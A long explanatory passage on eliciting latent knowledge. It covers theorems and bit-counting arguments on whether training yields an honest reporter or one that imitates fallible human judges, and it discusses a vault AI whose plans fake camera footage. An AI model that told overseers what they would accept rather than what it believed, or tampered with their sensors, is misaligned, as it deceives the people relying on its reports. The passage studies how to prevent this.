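The second person might also slip on a banana peel and label a scarf as a strawberry. Her beliefs don't explain that label. To predict it, the AI would have to learn that the button is more likely to go down when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. The argument therefore leads to a broader concept than imitating people, such as "whatever makes someone or something press the button," which would include a small robot that ran over and pressed it. A reporter that only answers questions can't press the button, but it could learn to predict whatever ends up in the file of labels, including typing errors.

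The AI can't clear up the confusion by experiment either. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic ones count, the person presses the button, and the AI learns that they do.

Yudkowsky thought the problem might appear only in very intelligent systems. An AI that doesn't understand people can't use a model of them to predict labels, so it may learn about strawberries first. It would switch to the more complicated explanation once it understood the second person well enough for that explanation to fit the labels better. So weaker models could answer honestly even if his argument is right, and tests on early versions might give no warning.

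He also considered forbidding any explanation that involves the second person, as too complicated or too far along the chain. The AI might get around this by defining "strawberry" with properties of the object so elaborate that they amount to a model of what fools her. To counter that, the concept could be kept from becoming more complex once the AI has learned it well. He didn't think the problem looked impossible.

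### How many mistakes it takes

Mistaken labels favor the simulator, but training may favor the translator for other reasons. If the translator's description is 100 bits shorter than the simulator's, and each extra bit halves a reporter's prior probability, then the translator is $2^{100}$ times as probable as the simulator before any labels come in.

Let both reporters allow a 1% chance that a label will differ from the one they expect. They do equally well on correct labels. Now people misjudge a poorly lit scene, as the simulator predicts they will. The simulator gave the mistaken label a probability of 99%, and the translator gave it 1%, so the translator loses

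$$\log_2 \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

of its lead. Fifteen such mistakes cost it 99.4 bits, which leaves it just ahead. The sixteenth brings the total to 106 and puts the simulator in front.

More generally, a translator with a lead of $A$ bits that allows a probability $\varepsilon$ of unexpected labels stays ahead after $k$ mistakes as long as

$$k \log_2 \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} < A.$$

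With an allowance of 10%, the translator would still be ahead after 31 mistakes. But the simulator predicts people's mistakes, so it doesn't need such a large allowance. If the simulator's allowance were 1%, the translator would lose about 0.14 bits on every correct label, and its lead would be gone after about 730 of them.

Sixteen mistakes cancel the translator's lead whether they are among ten thousand labels or a billion, because the total number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore hurts the translator. If 16 labels in 10,000 are wrong, then 100,000 labels contain about 160 mistakes, which give the translator a penalty of more than 1,000 bits.

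The calculation counts only mistakes that the simulator can predict. It also assumes that training picks the most probable reporter, which gradient descent does only roughly. The 100 bits are invented, and a real translator might have a much larger lead or none.

### Reducing the errors

Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as a secondary problem, because training might find the simulator even without them. They also point out that a method that favored the translator on perfect labels would tolerate some errors, like the fifteen mistakes in the example. Before deciding how clean the labels have to be, they want to know how many errors such a method could tolerate.

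One remedy is to stop training the reporter to match people's answers exactly. Two labelers who agree about the diamond may word their answers differently, and the simulator can get a lower loss by predicting the wording. Christiano and colleagues suggest generating an alternative to each answer and showing both to a person. The reporter's answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer should then almost never get a loss of 1, so the simulator has much less to gain.

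This rule is hard to apply when the reporter answers with probabilities. If the diamond stayed where it was, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance was not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. The proposed solution is for the reporter to answer about one definite course of events, drawn at random from those the predictor considers possible. Repeating this for many draws gives the probabilities.

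The forgiving rule doesn't help when people are confident and wrong. For those cases, the builders could train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken. The critic may often leave people too unsure to judge, which is acceptable as long as enough confident judgments remain. Christiano and colleagues think the critic's job is fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will say. But they worry that a sophisticated enough critic could make people doubt anything. They hope to prevent this with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

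The builders might need an error rate as low as one in a billion, and checking every label that carefully could be too expensive. If they have some scenes on which the two reporters disagree, they could instead use *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's answers would change without a given training example, to find the labels that push the reporter toward the simulator's answers. They would then recheck or discard those labels. This should work best when there are few mistakes. If people misjudged a hundred poorly lit scenes in the same way, removing any one of them would change little, because the other ninety-nine would still teach the same pattern.

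If a reporter can learn from fewer labeled examples, people have fewer chances to mislabel one. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably mean no errors. But the method that makes learning faster must not itself favor the simulator. Letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor might favor it, because the predictor may already contain a model of people. The reduction in labels may also be smallest where the owner most needs it, because a translator that is complicated compared with the predictor may take a lot of data to learn.

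One reply to the 2021 report suggests deliberately mislabeling some training points, because the errors could help detect deception. If the builders have another way to find out what happened in poorly lit scenes, they can also use people's known mistakes as a test, by checking whether the reporter repeats them on new scenes of this kind. Later experiments with flawed supervisors measured this kind of copying.

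### Truthful answers, honest answers and an evaluator

Even if the labels had no mistakes, training could still produce either reporter. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in June 2026, Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem about flawed feedback and another about perfect feedback.

They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with two special kinds of variables, a decision that the agent makes and a utility, which is the agent's score. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The diagram has no probability table for the decision, because the agent supplies one. This table is the agent's *policy*, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected score.

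One diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, describes how the environment really works, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes how the agent believes it works. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable $Y$ and it answers $D$. The answer is *truthful* if $D = Y$. It is *honest* if $D$ is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given its observations $o$:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = D \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } y.$$

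A football referee illustrates the difference between honesty and truthfulness. To judge offside, he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats a wrong call, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they took bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, and his mistake comes from a bad model of the world.

Friedl and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations settle the question. Even a predictor that gives a hidden theft a probability of 95% doesn't meet this demanding condition, because it will sometimes be wrong. Rewarding true answers can still encourage honesty in such cases, since the agent expects the most reward from the answer it thinks most likely. Similarly, a referee does best by calling what he thinks most likely if an infallible video review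 checks his decisions after the match.

The vault's owner has no infallible way to check the answers. To represent this, Friedl and colleagues add an *evaluator*, a variable $E$ for the person or system that judges the answers. The evaluator makes a best guess about $Y$, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

Their example is an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training code, and every label is right. The agent later encounters code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. During training, the agent could perform optimally either by predicting whether code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say, as an evaluation simulator does. These two policies give different answers on the flawed code.

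Statisticians can reward a forecaster for reporting real beliefs by scoring each forecast against the outcome. This works when the forecaster can expect a reward for that forecast. A reporter has to stay honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers and the owner may never learn what happened to the diamond.

### Mistakes that an agent can learn

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* during training, every robustly capable agent (one whose policy is optimal throughout training) is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

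The agent scores by matching the evaluator, so an optimal agent gives the answer that the evaluator is most likely to give. Suppose the agent can recognize a type of bug that the engineer misses 80% of the time. The agent would score in 80% of these cases by calling the code correct, and in only 20% by calling it incorrect. If the engineer missed the bug just 40% of the time, the honest answer would score more often, and the mistakes wouldn't be learnable in this sense. Occasional slips that nobody could predict aren't learnable either.

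Theorem 5.1 is only about agents with the best possible score, and for those agents one type of bug is enough to guarantee dishonesty. The translator in the earlier example was still learned despite fifteen mistakes because a strong enough preference for it can result in training ending with a slightly lower score.

The theorem's standard of honesty is also strict. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are, so one that was honest about everything except one type of bug would count as dishonest. The proof shows that a capable agent copies the engineer during training, but it doesn't limit what the agent does outside training. A reporter could repeat people's mistakes about poorly lit scenes and still tell the owner about a theft behind a faked video.

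Description length helps to show when that is likely. If the exception "in poor light, say what a person would say" takes 30 bits to describe, a translator with this exception keeps 70 bits of its 100-bit lead and matches the simulator on every label. Four such exceptions would take 120 bits, more than the whole lead, and the single rule "say what a person would say" would win. A few kinds of mistake, even frequent ones, might therefore produce a mostly honest reporter that imitates people only in those cases. If there were many different kinds, a reporter that always imitates people would be shorter to describe.

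The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its score. This rules out the small robot that presses the button and any other way of tampering with the evaluator.

### What perfect feedback leaves open

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is always right during training but errs in some situation outside it. Even then, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

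The proof compares two ways of scoring answers, one that gives a point for the true answer and one that gives a point for the evaluator's answer. Both reward the same answers throughout training, so an agent that is optimal under the second is also optimal under the first. Outside training, the agent keeps all its abilities and uses them to predict the evaluator's answers. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a capable agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

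The result is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. Under the same assumptions, training may also produce an honest agent, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome. It would hold even if only one training run in a million produced the simulator.

Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Their theorem covers only indifferent strategies, so it assumes that the developers can't rule out the simulator on the basis of inductive bias. Whether they can is the main point in dispute. The theorem would not apply to a regularizer that provably favored the translator. The theorem and the paper's conclusion both include the indifference condition, but the abstract omits it and concludes that no strategy based only on feedback about behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty.

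Two other assumptions make the developers' task easier. The first is that the developers and the agent share a set of variables, so nobody has to translate unfamiliar concepts. The second is that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world and errs only because it can't observe enough. The vault's owner, by contrast, is wrong partly because she underestimates how likely this plan is to fake the video. Dropping either assumption would make the model more realistic but would probably not make honesty easier to guarantee.

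The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals. It applies when the score depends only on things the developers can observe, which usually don't include an agent's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activations represent, to provide feedback. This would help most if researchers could tell which internal features were the beliefs. Christiano and colleagues expect that to be difficult when a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. Researchers would then have to choose between several interpretations of the same network, much as training could produce any of several reporters.

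Theorem 5.2 also requires at least one situation outside training in which the evaluator errs. In the vault, these situations are the plans that would fool the owner. If better-informed people provided the labels, there would be fewer such plans, but the theorem would still apply as long as at least one plan could fool them.

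## Reporters that imitate better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get labels from better-informed people. For each, they try to imagine a reporter that fits all the new labels but still gives false answers, and they succeed every time. These reporters simulate someone who knows more than an ordinary viewer, but Christiano and colleagues still call them human simulators for convenience.

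### Labels from the person who planned the trick

One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator then writes the labels, since she knows whether she faked the video.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator finds three and builds her plan around one of them. An observer who checks three at random will miss that one 97% of the time and, finding no sign of tampering, conclude that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates him then answers that the diamond is safe, but the operator has labeled it gone. The direct translator's answer matches her label as long as the predictor detected the tampering.

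These labels rule out a reporter that simulates the ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough observer. The operator's trick uses only ideas people already have, and the observer could follow it if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore check for all hundred vulnerabilities, reach number 9 and report the theft, while still reasoning entirely in human concepts from the actions and the forecast video.

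Perfect reasoning of this kind would take far too much computation. If the operator encrypted a message, for example, an observer might need exponentially long to decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, and they argue that this is good enough to match the translator in training. A predictor that correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show must have identified the vulnerability, so a reporter doing its best should identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the translator gives the wrong answer as well. No training example then favors the translator, unless the builders can find problems that the predictor has solved but that would take the reporter too much computation to solve again.

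### An attack based on unknown physics

The best-effort reporter fails when a plan depends on something that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine that certain harmless-looking conditions make transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, corrupt a computer's memory for physical reasons that people haven't discovered. The predictor has learned about this effect because it helps to forecast videos. The search finds a plan that uses the effect to tamper with the camera, so the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it.

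The translator reports the theft. The best-effort reporter checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, finds none, and answers that the diamond is safe. Thinking longer doesn't help it, because the missing fact is not in the human model. It should even be more confident than a careless reporter, since it has ruled out every way of faking the video that people know about.

The reporter learned from the labels of an operator who knows what she did, so to predict what she would say about the transistor plan, it has to imagine how she came to carry it out. Christiano and colleagues suggest that she would probably have hit on the plan by accident, so the result would surprise her too. They admit that this isn't the most likely explanation for such an elaborate plan. It might be more likely that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now running the vault. But they think a reporter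 could plausibly generalize in this naive way, because nothing so improbable ever happened in training.

### Assistants that extend human knowledge

If people don't know the physics, perhaps AI systems could help them learn it. Christiano and colleagues use the phrase "doing science" for everything people do to improve their model of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could do much of this work, and faster. An operator who had learned about the transistors could use them to fool the observers and then label the video correctly. A reporter limited to people's old model of the world would get that example wrong.

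The assistants might be dishonest. Several proposals, including debate, address this by repeatedly splitting a task into smaller ones until people can check the smallest directly. Nobody knows whether these proposals would work, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they do, and that the assistants describe their findings as honestly as they can. They believe that even these assumptions do not rule out a bad reporter that does its best inference in the best world model people could reach with the assistants they have the resources to run.

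The amount of computation matters because Christiano and colleagues want an honest reporter to add only a little to what training the AI would take without one. If honesty took much more computation, some developers would probably do without it. The predictor learns by gradient descent, while people have to learn through steps they understand, and there is no particular reason why gaining the same knowledge should take the same amount of computation both ways. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second model would take much more computation to train.

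If so, the budget may run out while the predictor still has information that the assisted operator lacks. She and her assistants would find no mistakes in the reporter's answers during training. The vault's search could later find a plan that exploits this gap, and the reporter's answers would not reveal it.

### Adopting the most predictive world model

If gradient descent is the cheaper way to learn, people might use it to improve their own beliefs. *Imitative generalization* trains a model to predict what people, helped by AI, would forecast if they accepted some proposed change to their view of the world. A search then looks for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. In symbols, it looks for

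$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log_2 P_H(\text{data}\mid z)+\log_2 P_H(z)\Big],$$

where $z$ is a proposed change, $P_H(\text{data}\mid z)$ is the probability that people who accepted it would give to the recorded data, and $P_H(z)$ is how probable they thought it beforehand. Suppose people give the transistor effect a probability of one in a thousand. That costs it about 10 bits. If accepting it makes the recorded videos $2^{50}$ times as probable, it gains 50 bits, and the search prefers it by 40.

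Ideally, this would add the new physics without changing people's ideas about diamonds and robbers. An operator who accepted the change could then label the transistor attack correctly. But the world model that forecasts best may not contain diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. The model might also keep a variable called "diamond" but change what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

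Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer that can run it, and a program that turns the results into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules. With the code, they might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to familiar things, and the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model they might receive, and they can't yet do so. If the builders just search for a reporter that fits the labels people can give, they may get a human simulator again.

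### A series of better judges

In the discussion of the 2021 report, one participant suggested a way to make imitation fail repeatedly during training. The builders use a hundred judges, $H(1)$ to $H(100)$, each harder to fool than the one before. $H(1)$ is very easy to fool, and $H(100)$ is at human level. The builders start with $H(1)$, and if the reporter learns to simulate that judge, they penalize it severely and move on to $H(2)$. After enough penalties, the reporter might learn a general rule against deceiving anyone.

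To see what a reporter would learn from the labels, suppose each judge $H(n)$ knows about the first $n$ of the camera's hundred vulnerabilities. A thief has stolen the diamond and faked the video to hide the theft, and each judge says whether the diamond is still there.

| How the thief faked the video | $H(10)$ | $H(50)$ | $H(100)$ | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability 9 | No | No | No | No |
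| Vulnerability 42 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vulnerability 90 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The transistor effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The labels from $H(100)$ rule out simulating $H(10)$ or $H(50)$, but not simulating $H(100)$. One critic expected the reporter to switch to imitating $H(2)$ after imitating $H(1)$ failed, and then to $H(3)$. It might later learn to skip to $H(5)$ or $H(10)$, because each penalty is evidence that it should have imitated a better judge. Answering honestly works in every round, but so does imitating $H(100)$.

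Training could therefore produce a reporter that simulates some $H(M)$ instead of answering truthfully. $M$ could be smaller than $N$. For example, if nobody used vulnerabilities 81 to 100 in training, a simulator of $H(80)$ would fit every label. $M$ could also be larger than $N$ if the reporter extrapolated the series to a judge who didn't exist. That judge would be harder to fool than $H(N)$, but might still not know about the transistors.

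The participant who made the proposal then suggested hiding the verdicts of the best judge, $H(100)$, from the reporter. The reporter would see labels from $H(1)$, about 10% of them deliberately wrong, and the builders would use $H(100)$'s verdicts to decide its reward. It would earn 1 point for confirming a correct label and 10 for correcting a wrong one, and lose 1,000 for any other answer. He asked how the reporter could learn to simulate $H(100)$ without seeing those verdicts. It would learn what $H(100)$ thinks from the rewards, because the highest-scoring answer to a yes-or-no question is always the one $H(100)$ would give. The training data doesn't directly demonstrate how to simulate $H(100)$ or how to translate the predictor's beliefs, and simulation may be easier to learn.

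He also suggested making the judge unpredictable by choosing 50 experts at random from a pool of 100 for each example. A reporter that doesn't know which committee will grade it can do best by giving the answer that most committees would give. It couldn't simulate all of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible committees, but it could estimate that answer by simulating a few.

### Telling the reporter who wrote each label

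The builders could also tag every label with the judge who wrote it. The reporter could then treat the wrong answer about vulnerability 42 as a fact about $H(10)$ rather than about the diamond. This would let the builders use labels from weak judges without teaching the reporter that those judges are always right.

However, the tagged labels only teach the reporter what each judge would say. They are examples of a function $f(x,n)$, where $x$ is the scene and $n$ is a judge from 1 to $N$. The owner wants the truth rather than any judge's opinion, so she might ask for the answer with the tag "truth." If no training example had that tag, the reporter could answer as $H(N)$, as an imaginary better judge, or as the translator, and still fit all the labels. If some did, somebody must have decided what was true in those cases, and the reporter could learn to imitate that person.

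A judge's answer depends only on what the judge sees and knows, so the reporter can predict it from the forecast video and a description of the judge, without finding out where the diamond is. Tags would be more useful if the easiest way to predict all the judges were to work out what really happened and then allow for what each judge would miss. The reporter would then contain a translation of the predictor's beliefs, which the builders could try to extract.

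### Whether anyone could afford a judge who is never fooled

A simulated judge who is never fooled gives the same answers as the direct translator, so the owner wouldn't need to care which one she had. The judge would only have to answer the owner's questions correctly for every plan the search might propose, not understand everything the predictor knows.

A judge that is very rarely fooled may still not be good enough, because the search looks for plans with good-looking videos. If the judge is wrong about one plan in a million, a search through a billion plans will find about a thousand that fool it. Those plans could be among the highest rated if faking the video is easier than stopping the thief.

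Researchers disagree about whether such a judge is practical. A reporter may need few labels, so its builders could use a lot of computation on each. Suppose they train the predictor on $10^{11}$ videos and the reporter on 10,000 labels. They could use as much computation on each label as on a million videos and add only 10% to the total. But this estimate excludes the computation needed to train assistants who can discover and explain what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues worry about this training, though they say only that it could plausibly require too much computation. They accept that their objection would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can.

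People might also catch the tampering without understanding how it worked. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases in which proposals based on two hopes would fail. The first hope is that AI could help design new sensors or experiments that would reveal something wrong. For example, a person who weighed the pedestal could notice that the diamond was missing without knowing about transistors. The second is that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering, perhaps because both exploit the same unknown physics.

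The method with AI assistants probably wouldn't work even with an unlimited budget, at least not without a lot more work, according to a guess given in reply to a reader's question. The builders would still have a finite number of training examples, and people might never work out all the relevant science, however long they had.

Some optimists think nobody will need a judge who can keep up with an arbitrarily intelligent predictor. As Christiano and colleagues describe this view, developers would use debate and similar methods to train only weaker systems, whose work people can still check in small pieces. Those systems would then help solve the alignment problem for stronger ones. For this to work, these systems would have to help find a solution before anyone relied on a predictor that knew more than the assisted judges could learn.

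## Which reporter is simpler to describe

Christiano and colleagues found a human simulator to fit each set of labels they considered. Something other than the labels would therefore have to lead training to produce the direct translator, and the most familiar candidate is a bias toward simple functions. Whether that would help depends on which reporter is simpler.

### Counting bits

The usual measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits it takes to specify a function in some fixed language. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely options takes about 10 bits, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If a function $f$ has prior probability $p(f)$, its description length is

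$$K(f) = -\log_2 p(f).$$

The length also depends on what is already available. $K(f \mid g)$ is the number of bits needed to specify $f$ for someone who already has $g$. A reporter attached to a predictor can use anything the predictor has computed, so the reporter's description doesn't need to repeat those computations.

Gradient descent doesn't measure how many bits it takes to describe a reporter, so Christiano and colleagues mention rough substitutes, such as stopping training early or penalizing the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. They don't choose among these because they think one counterexample defeats essentially all of them.

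### What each reporter has to contain

The main reason to expect the translator to be simpler is that it doesn't have to model how a person reasons. To answer questions about the diamond, it needs a rule for finding diamonds in the predictor's internal state. The simulator has to work out from a video what a person would conclude, so it must contain the person's concepts, the relationships among them (such as that diamonds stay put unless someone moves them, or that thieves prefer the dark), a procedure for inference and a way to extract the observations.

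Narrower questions should increase the translator's advantage. Suppose the builders train a reporter only to say which places contain diamonds. The translator then needs just a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model, since a person might use any part of it to interpret a video. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because the builders could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

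Christiano's formulas make the comparison more exact. Both reporters need the human states $S$ and the function $\text{Answer}$, which turns beliefs about those states into words. The translator also needs the correspondence $c$. The simulator needs $P$, the person's expectations about how the world behaves, and $O$, which says what a person would observe. Leaving aside the inference procedure, the translator is shorter if

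$$K(c \mid \text{shared}) < K(P, O \mid \text{shared}),$$

where "shared" stands for the predictor together with $S$ and $\text{Answer}$.

### How the order can reverse

The size of the human model sets an upper limit on the right-hand side, however large the predictor becomes, but the left-hand side has no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that gives the number of people in a room. If the predictor tracks solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for recognizing which ones are people. If the predictor tracks molecules, the translator also has to specify which collections of molecules make up a body. Tracking atoms would add another layer to the translation, and tracking fields would add one more.

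For instance, suppose the simulator takes 100,000 bits to describe. The translator takes 20,000 when the predictor uses solid bodies, and each further layer adds 30,000. The translator is still shorter for a predictor that uses atoms, at 80,000 bits, but it grows to 110,000 for one that uses fields, and a preference for simplicity would then favor the simulator. Restricting the reporter to one kind of question would delay the point where the simulator becomes simpler but not prevent it.

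A larger predictor needs a longer translator only if the growth changes how the predictor represents the things people ask about. A predictor that also learned about tides would be larger, but the rule for finding diamonds could stay the same. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which one reasoner's variable is a function of another's, but it doesn't limit how long that function is.

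Christiano and colleagues don't consider the physics example very realistic, and they point out that the layers would eventually run out. They suspect that this kind of mismatch would be among the easier ones to handle. They worry more about predictors whose computations people wouldn't recognize as abstractions at all. When they wrote, researchers understood some of what happens inside large language models but not much of the rest. They thought it possible that these models mostly use human concepts, and also possible that some of their computation has no short explanation in human terms. Their argument therefore shows that a preference for simplicity can favor the simulator, but not that it will for any particular predictor.

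### Two ways to make the simulator cheap

If the predictor already models the people in the videos, $K(P, O \mid \text{shared})$ could be small. The reporter would then only have to find where the predictor represents what the labeler will enter into the training set. Christiano raises this concern in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). An AI that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to get a low loss, but it may have to build new machinery to put its own beliefs into words.

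The simulator can also be the shorter reporter when it has to describe people from scratch. Its description must then include the whole human model, but the translator's description may be even longer.

The 2021 report treats this as the harder case. If the builders stopped the reporter from using the predictor's model of people, the reporter could still learn a model of its own. A preference for simplicity wouldn't prevent that, because it would favor the simulator, so the builders would need some other method. Christiano and colleagues expect the two kinds of simulator to behave alike in most other respects, so a method that works against a self-contained simulator should also work against one that uses the predictor's model. The self-contained simulator also requires fewer assumptions, because it could arise in any domain, even one where the predictor hasn't learned about people.

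A model of people inside the predictor might also help the translator by supplying information about what words mean. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would change the outcome. They expect the simulator to gain as much from the same information, so the comparison again depends on the rest of the predictor.

### Making honesty pay for itself

Before the report, Christiano had proposed a way to remove the simulator's advantage when it reuses parts of the predictor. In his example, the predictor's world model takes a trillion bits to describe. An output stage, or *head*, that answers honestly takes another 10,000 bits, because it has to connect natural language with the world model. A head that imitates people takes only 1,000 extra bits.

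| | World model | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | $N$ | 10,000 | $N + 10{,}000$ |
| Imitation of people | $N$ | 1,000 | $N + 1{,}000$ |

The difference of 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but it makes the imitating model $2^{9{,}000}$ times as probable. Christiano thought the honest model was longer because it describes language twice, first in the world model, which contains people who speak it, and again in the honest head. The imitating model describes the people and gets the language from them. He wanted to reverse this by describing the language first and using it to shorten the description of the people.

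His scheme gives the model both heads and chooses its parameters in two stages. The first stage sets the heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model at random and starts again whenever the heads disagree on any training question. The honest head answers from the facts, and the imitating head answers as the people in the world model would. The two heads agree only if those people use language correctly.

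Throwing out candidates saves bits. If only one candidate in 1,024 passes a test, it takes 10 fewer bits to pick out one of those that pass. Let $a$ stand for the choices made in the first stage and $b$ for those made in the second. The description length under the scheme is

$$K_{\text{two-stage}}(a,b) = -\log_2 p(a,b) + \log_2 \Pr(\text{heads agree} \mid a).$$

The last term is negative unless agreement is certain. Christiano supposes that a randomly filled-in population is about as likely to use language correctly as a randomly chosen honest head, which has a probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$. Requiring agreement then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

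$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000.$$

The honest head shortens the description of people by enough to offset the bits needed to describe the head itself. A model with two identical imitating heads also takes $N + 1{,}000$ bits. Its second head is a copy and adds almost no bits, but its heads always agree, so it saves none either. The scheme therefore produces a tie, and Christiano didn't believe it could do better than that.

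An ordinary preference for short descriptions could in principle lead to the same saving, but the trained model would then have to search for a suitable population every time it ran, which would be far too slow. Christiano's scheme does the search during training, and he was optimistic about finding an efficient way to do it.

### Using two kinds of labels to break the tie

To give honesty an advantage, Christiano added a second way of producing labels. In the simple process, a person in the scene says what is happening. In the complex process, the builders collect camera footage, answers from many people and records from computers, then try their best to find the truth, perhaps with AI assistance.

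The method uses a small dataset on which the simple process is right. A large dataset includes the small one plus some cases, perhaps a tenth as many, in which the simple process is wrong and the complex process catches the mistake. The heads have to agree only on the small dataset, but the first head must fit all the labels in the large one.

A first head that imitates the simple process fails on the added cases. One that imitates the complex process fits them, but Christiano supposes that it takes 2,000 bits to describe, because the complex process may involve AI systems as large as the model itself, which are hard for the model to represent. The main possibilities then compare as follows.

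| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates the simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Honest | Imitates the complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Imitates the complex process | The same | 2,000 | 0 | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Imitates the complex process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | $N + 2{,}000$ |
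| Honest | The same | 10,000 | 0 | $N + 10{,}000$ |

The model with the shortest description has an honest first head, which the builders would use to answer their questions. The better labels only have to rule out the simplest kind of imitation, because the honest model has a shorter description than models that use the other kinds.

Another possible pair has a first head that imitates the complex process and a second that imitates the simple one. This pair takes at least 2,000 bits to describe, so it loses only if the heads' agreement saves fewer than 1,000 bits. Christiano thought the saving would probably be that small, because the two processes usually give the same answer whatever the people in the world model are like. But he called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic." He worried most that imitating the simple process efficiently might require the same complicated tricks as imitating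 the complex one, which would remove the 1,000-bit advantage.

### Hubinger's attacks on the scheme

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, examined it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He considers models that hold a set of basic statements about an input $x$, deduce further statements from them, and use the results to answer a question $q$. With $A$ for the basic statements and $D$ for deduction, the honest model $M^+$ and the mimicking model $M^-$ are

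$$M^{+}(x,q) = f^{+}\big(q, D(A(x))\big), \qquad M^{-}(x,q) = f^{-}\big(q, D(A(x))\big).$$

Only the last step differs. The honest head $f^+$ turns "Is the diamond still in the room?" into an internal statement about the diamond, checks what the model has deduced about it, and puts the result into words. The mimicking head $f^-$ treats the question as a string of characters, looks for a deduced statement about what a person would say in reply to that string, and repeats the reply.

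Hubinger isn't certain that an ordinary preference for simplicity favors $f^-$. A world model that includes people has to contain a lot of information about language, which $f^+$ could reuse, and he finds it very plausible that this would cancel the advantage of $f^-$. But it might not if the model represents people as collections of neurons, since the meanings of words would then be hard to extract. The model might instead represent human reasoning at a higher level, including people's biases. The shortest way for $f^+$ to use that representation would be to copy the biases too, so it would answer much as $f^-$ does.

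He therefore assumes that the mimicking head is simpler, and looks for models that would defeat Christiano's scheme. One attack exploits the fact that the scheme lets the first stage choose how the heads compute their answers. Through this choice, the first stage can make the second stage pass almost any test on the training data, using only the extra bits needed to describe the test. A mimicking model could require the world model to predict one part of each training video from another. Very few world models can do this, so the test saves an enormous number of bits.

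The honest model can use the same test along with its own. But a world model that predicts the training videos may already contain people who talk as real people do, in which case requiring the heads to agree rules out few further candidates. If this requirement saves 500 bits instead of 10,000, the honest model needs 10,500 bits beyond what the two models share, and the mimicking model needs 1,000.

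Hubinger's repair requires agreement on all possible inputs, so that the test contains no information about the training data. To exploit this version in the same way, a mimicking model would need to distinguish real videos from all the others, which might take nearly as many bits as the world model. But people will be wrong about many of these inputs, and an honest head shouldn't have to agree with them there, so the repaired test applies only where the person in the world model should be able to understand the situation.

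This allows an attack that Hubinger calls "rocks for brains." The second stage can fill in a person who understands nothing, so the test never applies and the candidate passes. If one candidate in a million is like this, at least one in a million passes, so the test saves at most about 20 bits and the honest model takes at least $N + 10{,}980$ bits. The final model must still contain realistic people to fit the training data, but its honest head now adds more bits than the test saves.

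Hubinger considered the first attack essentially fatal to Christiano's version and "rocks for brains" essentially fatal to the repaired one. He suggested requiring agreement on basic facts about the world, defined without reference to any model of a person. He didn't expect such a definition to be especially hard to find.

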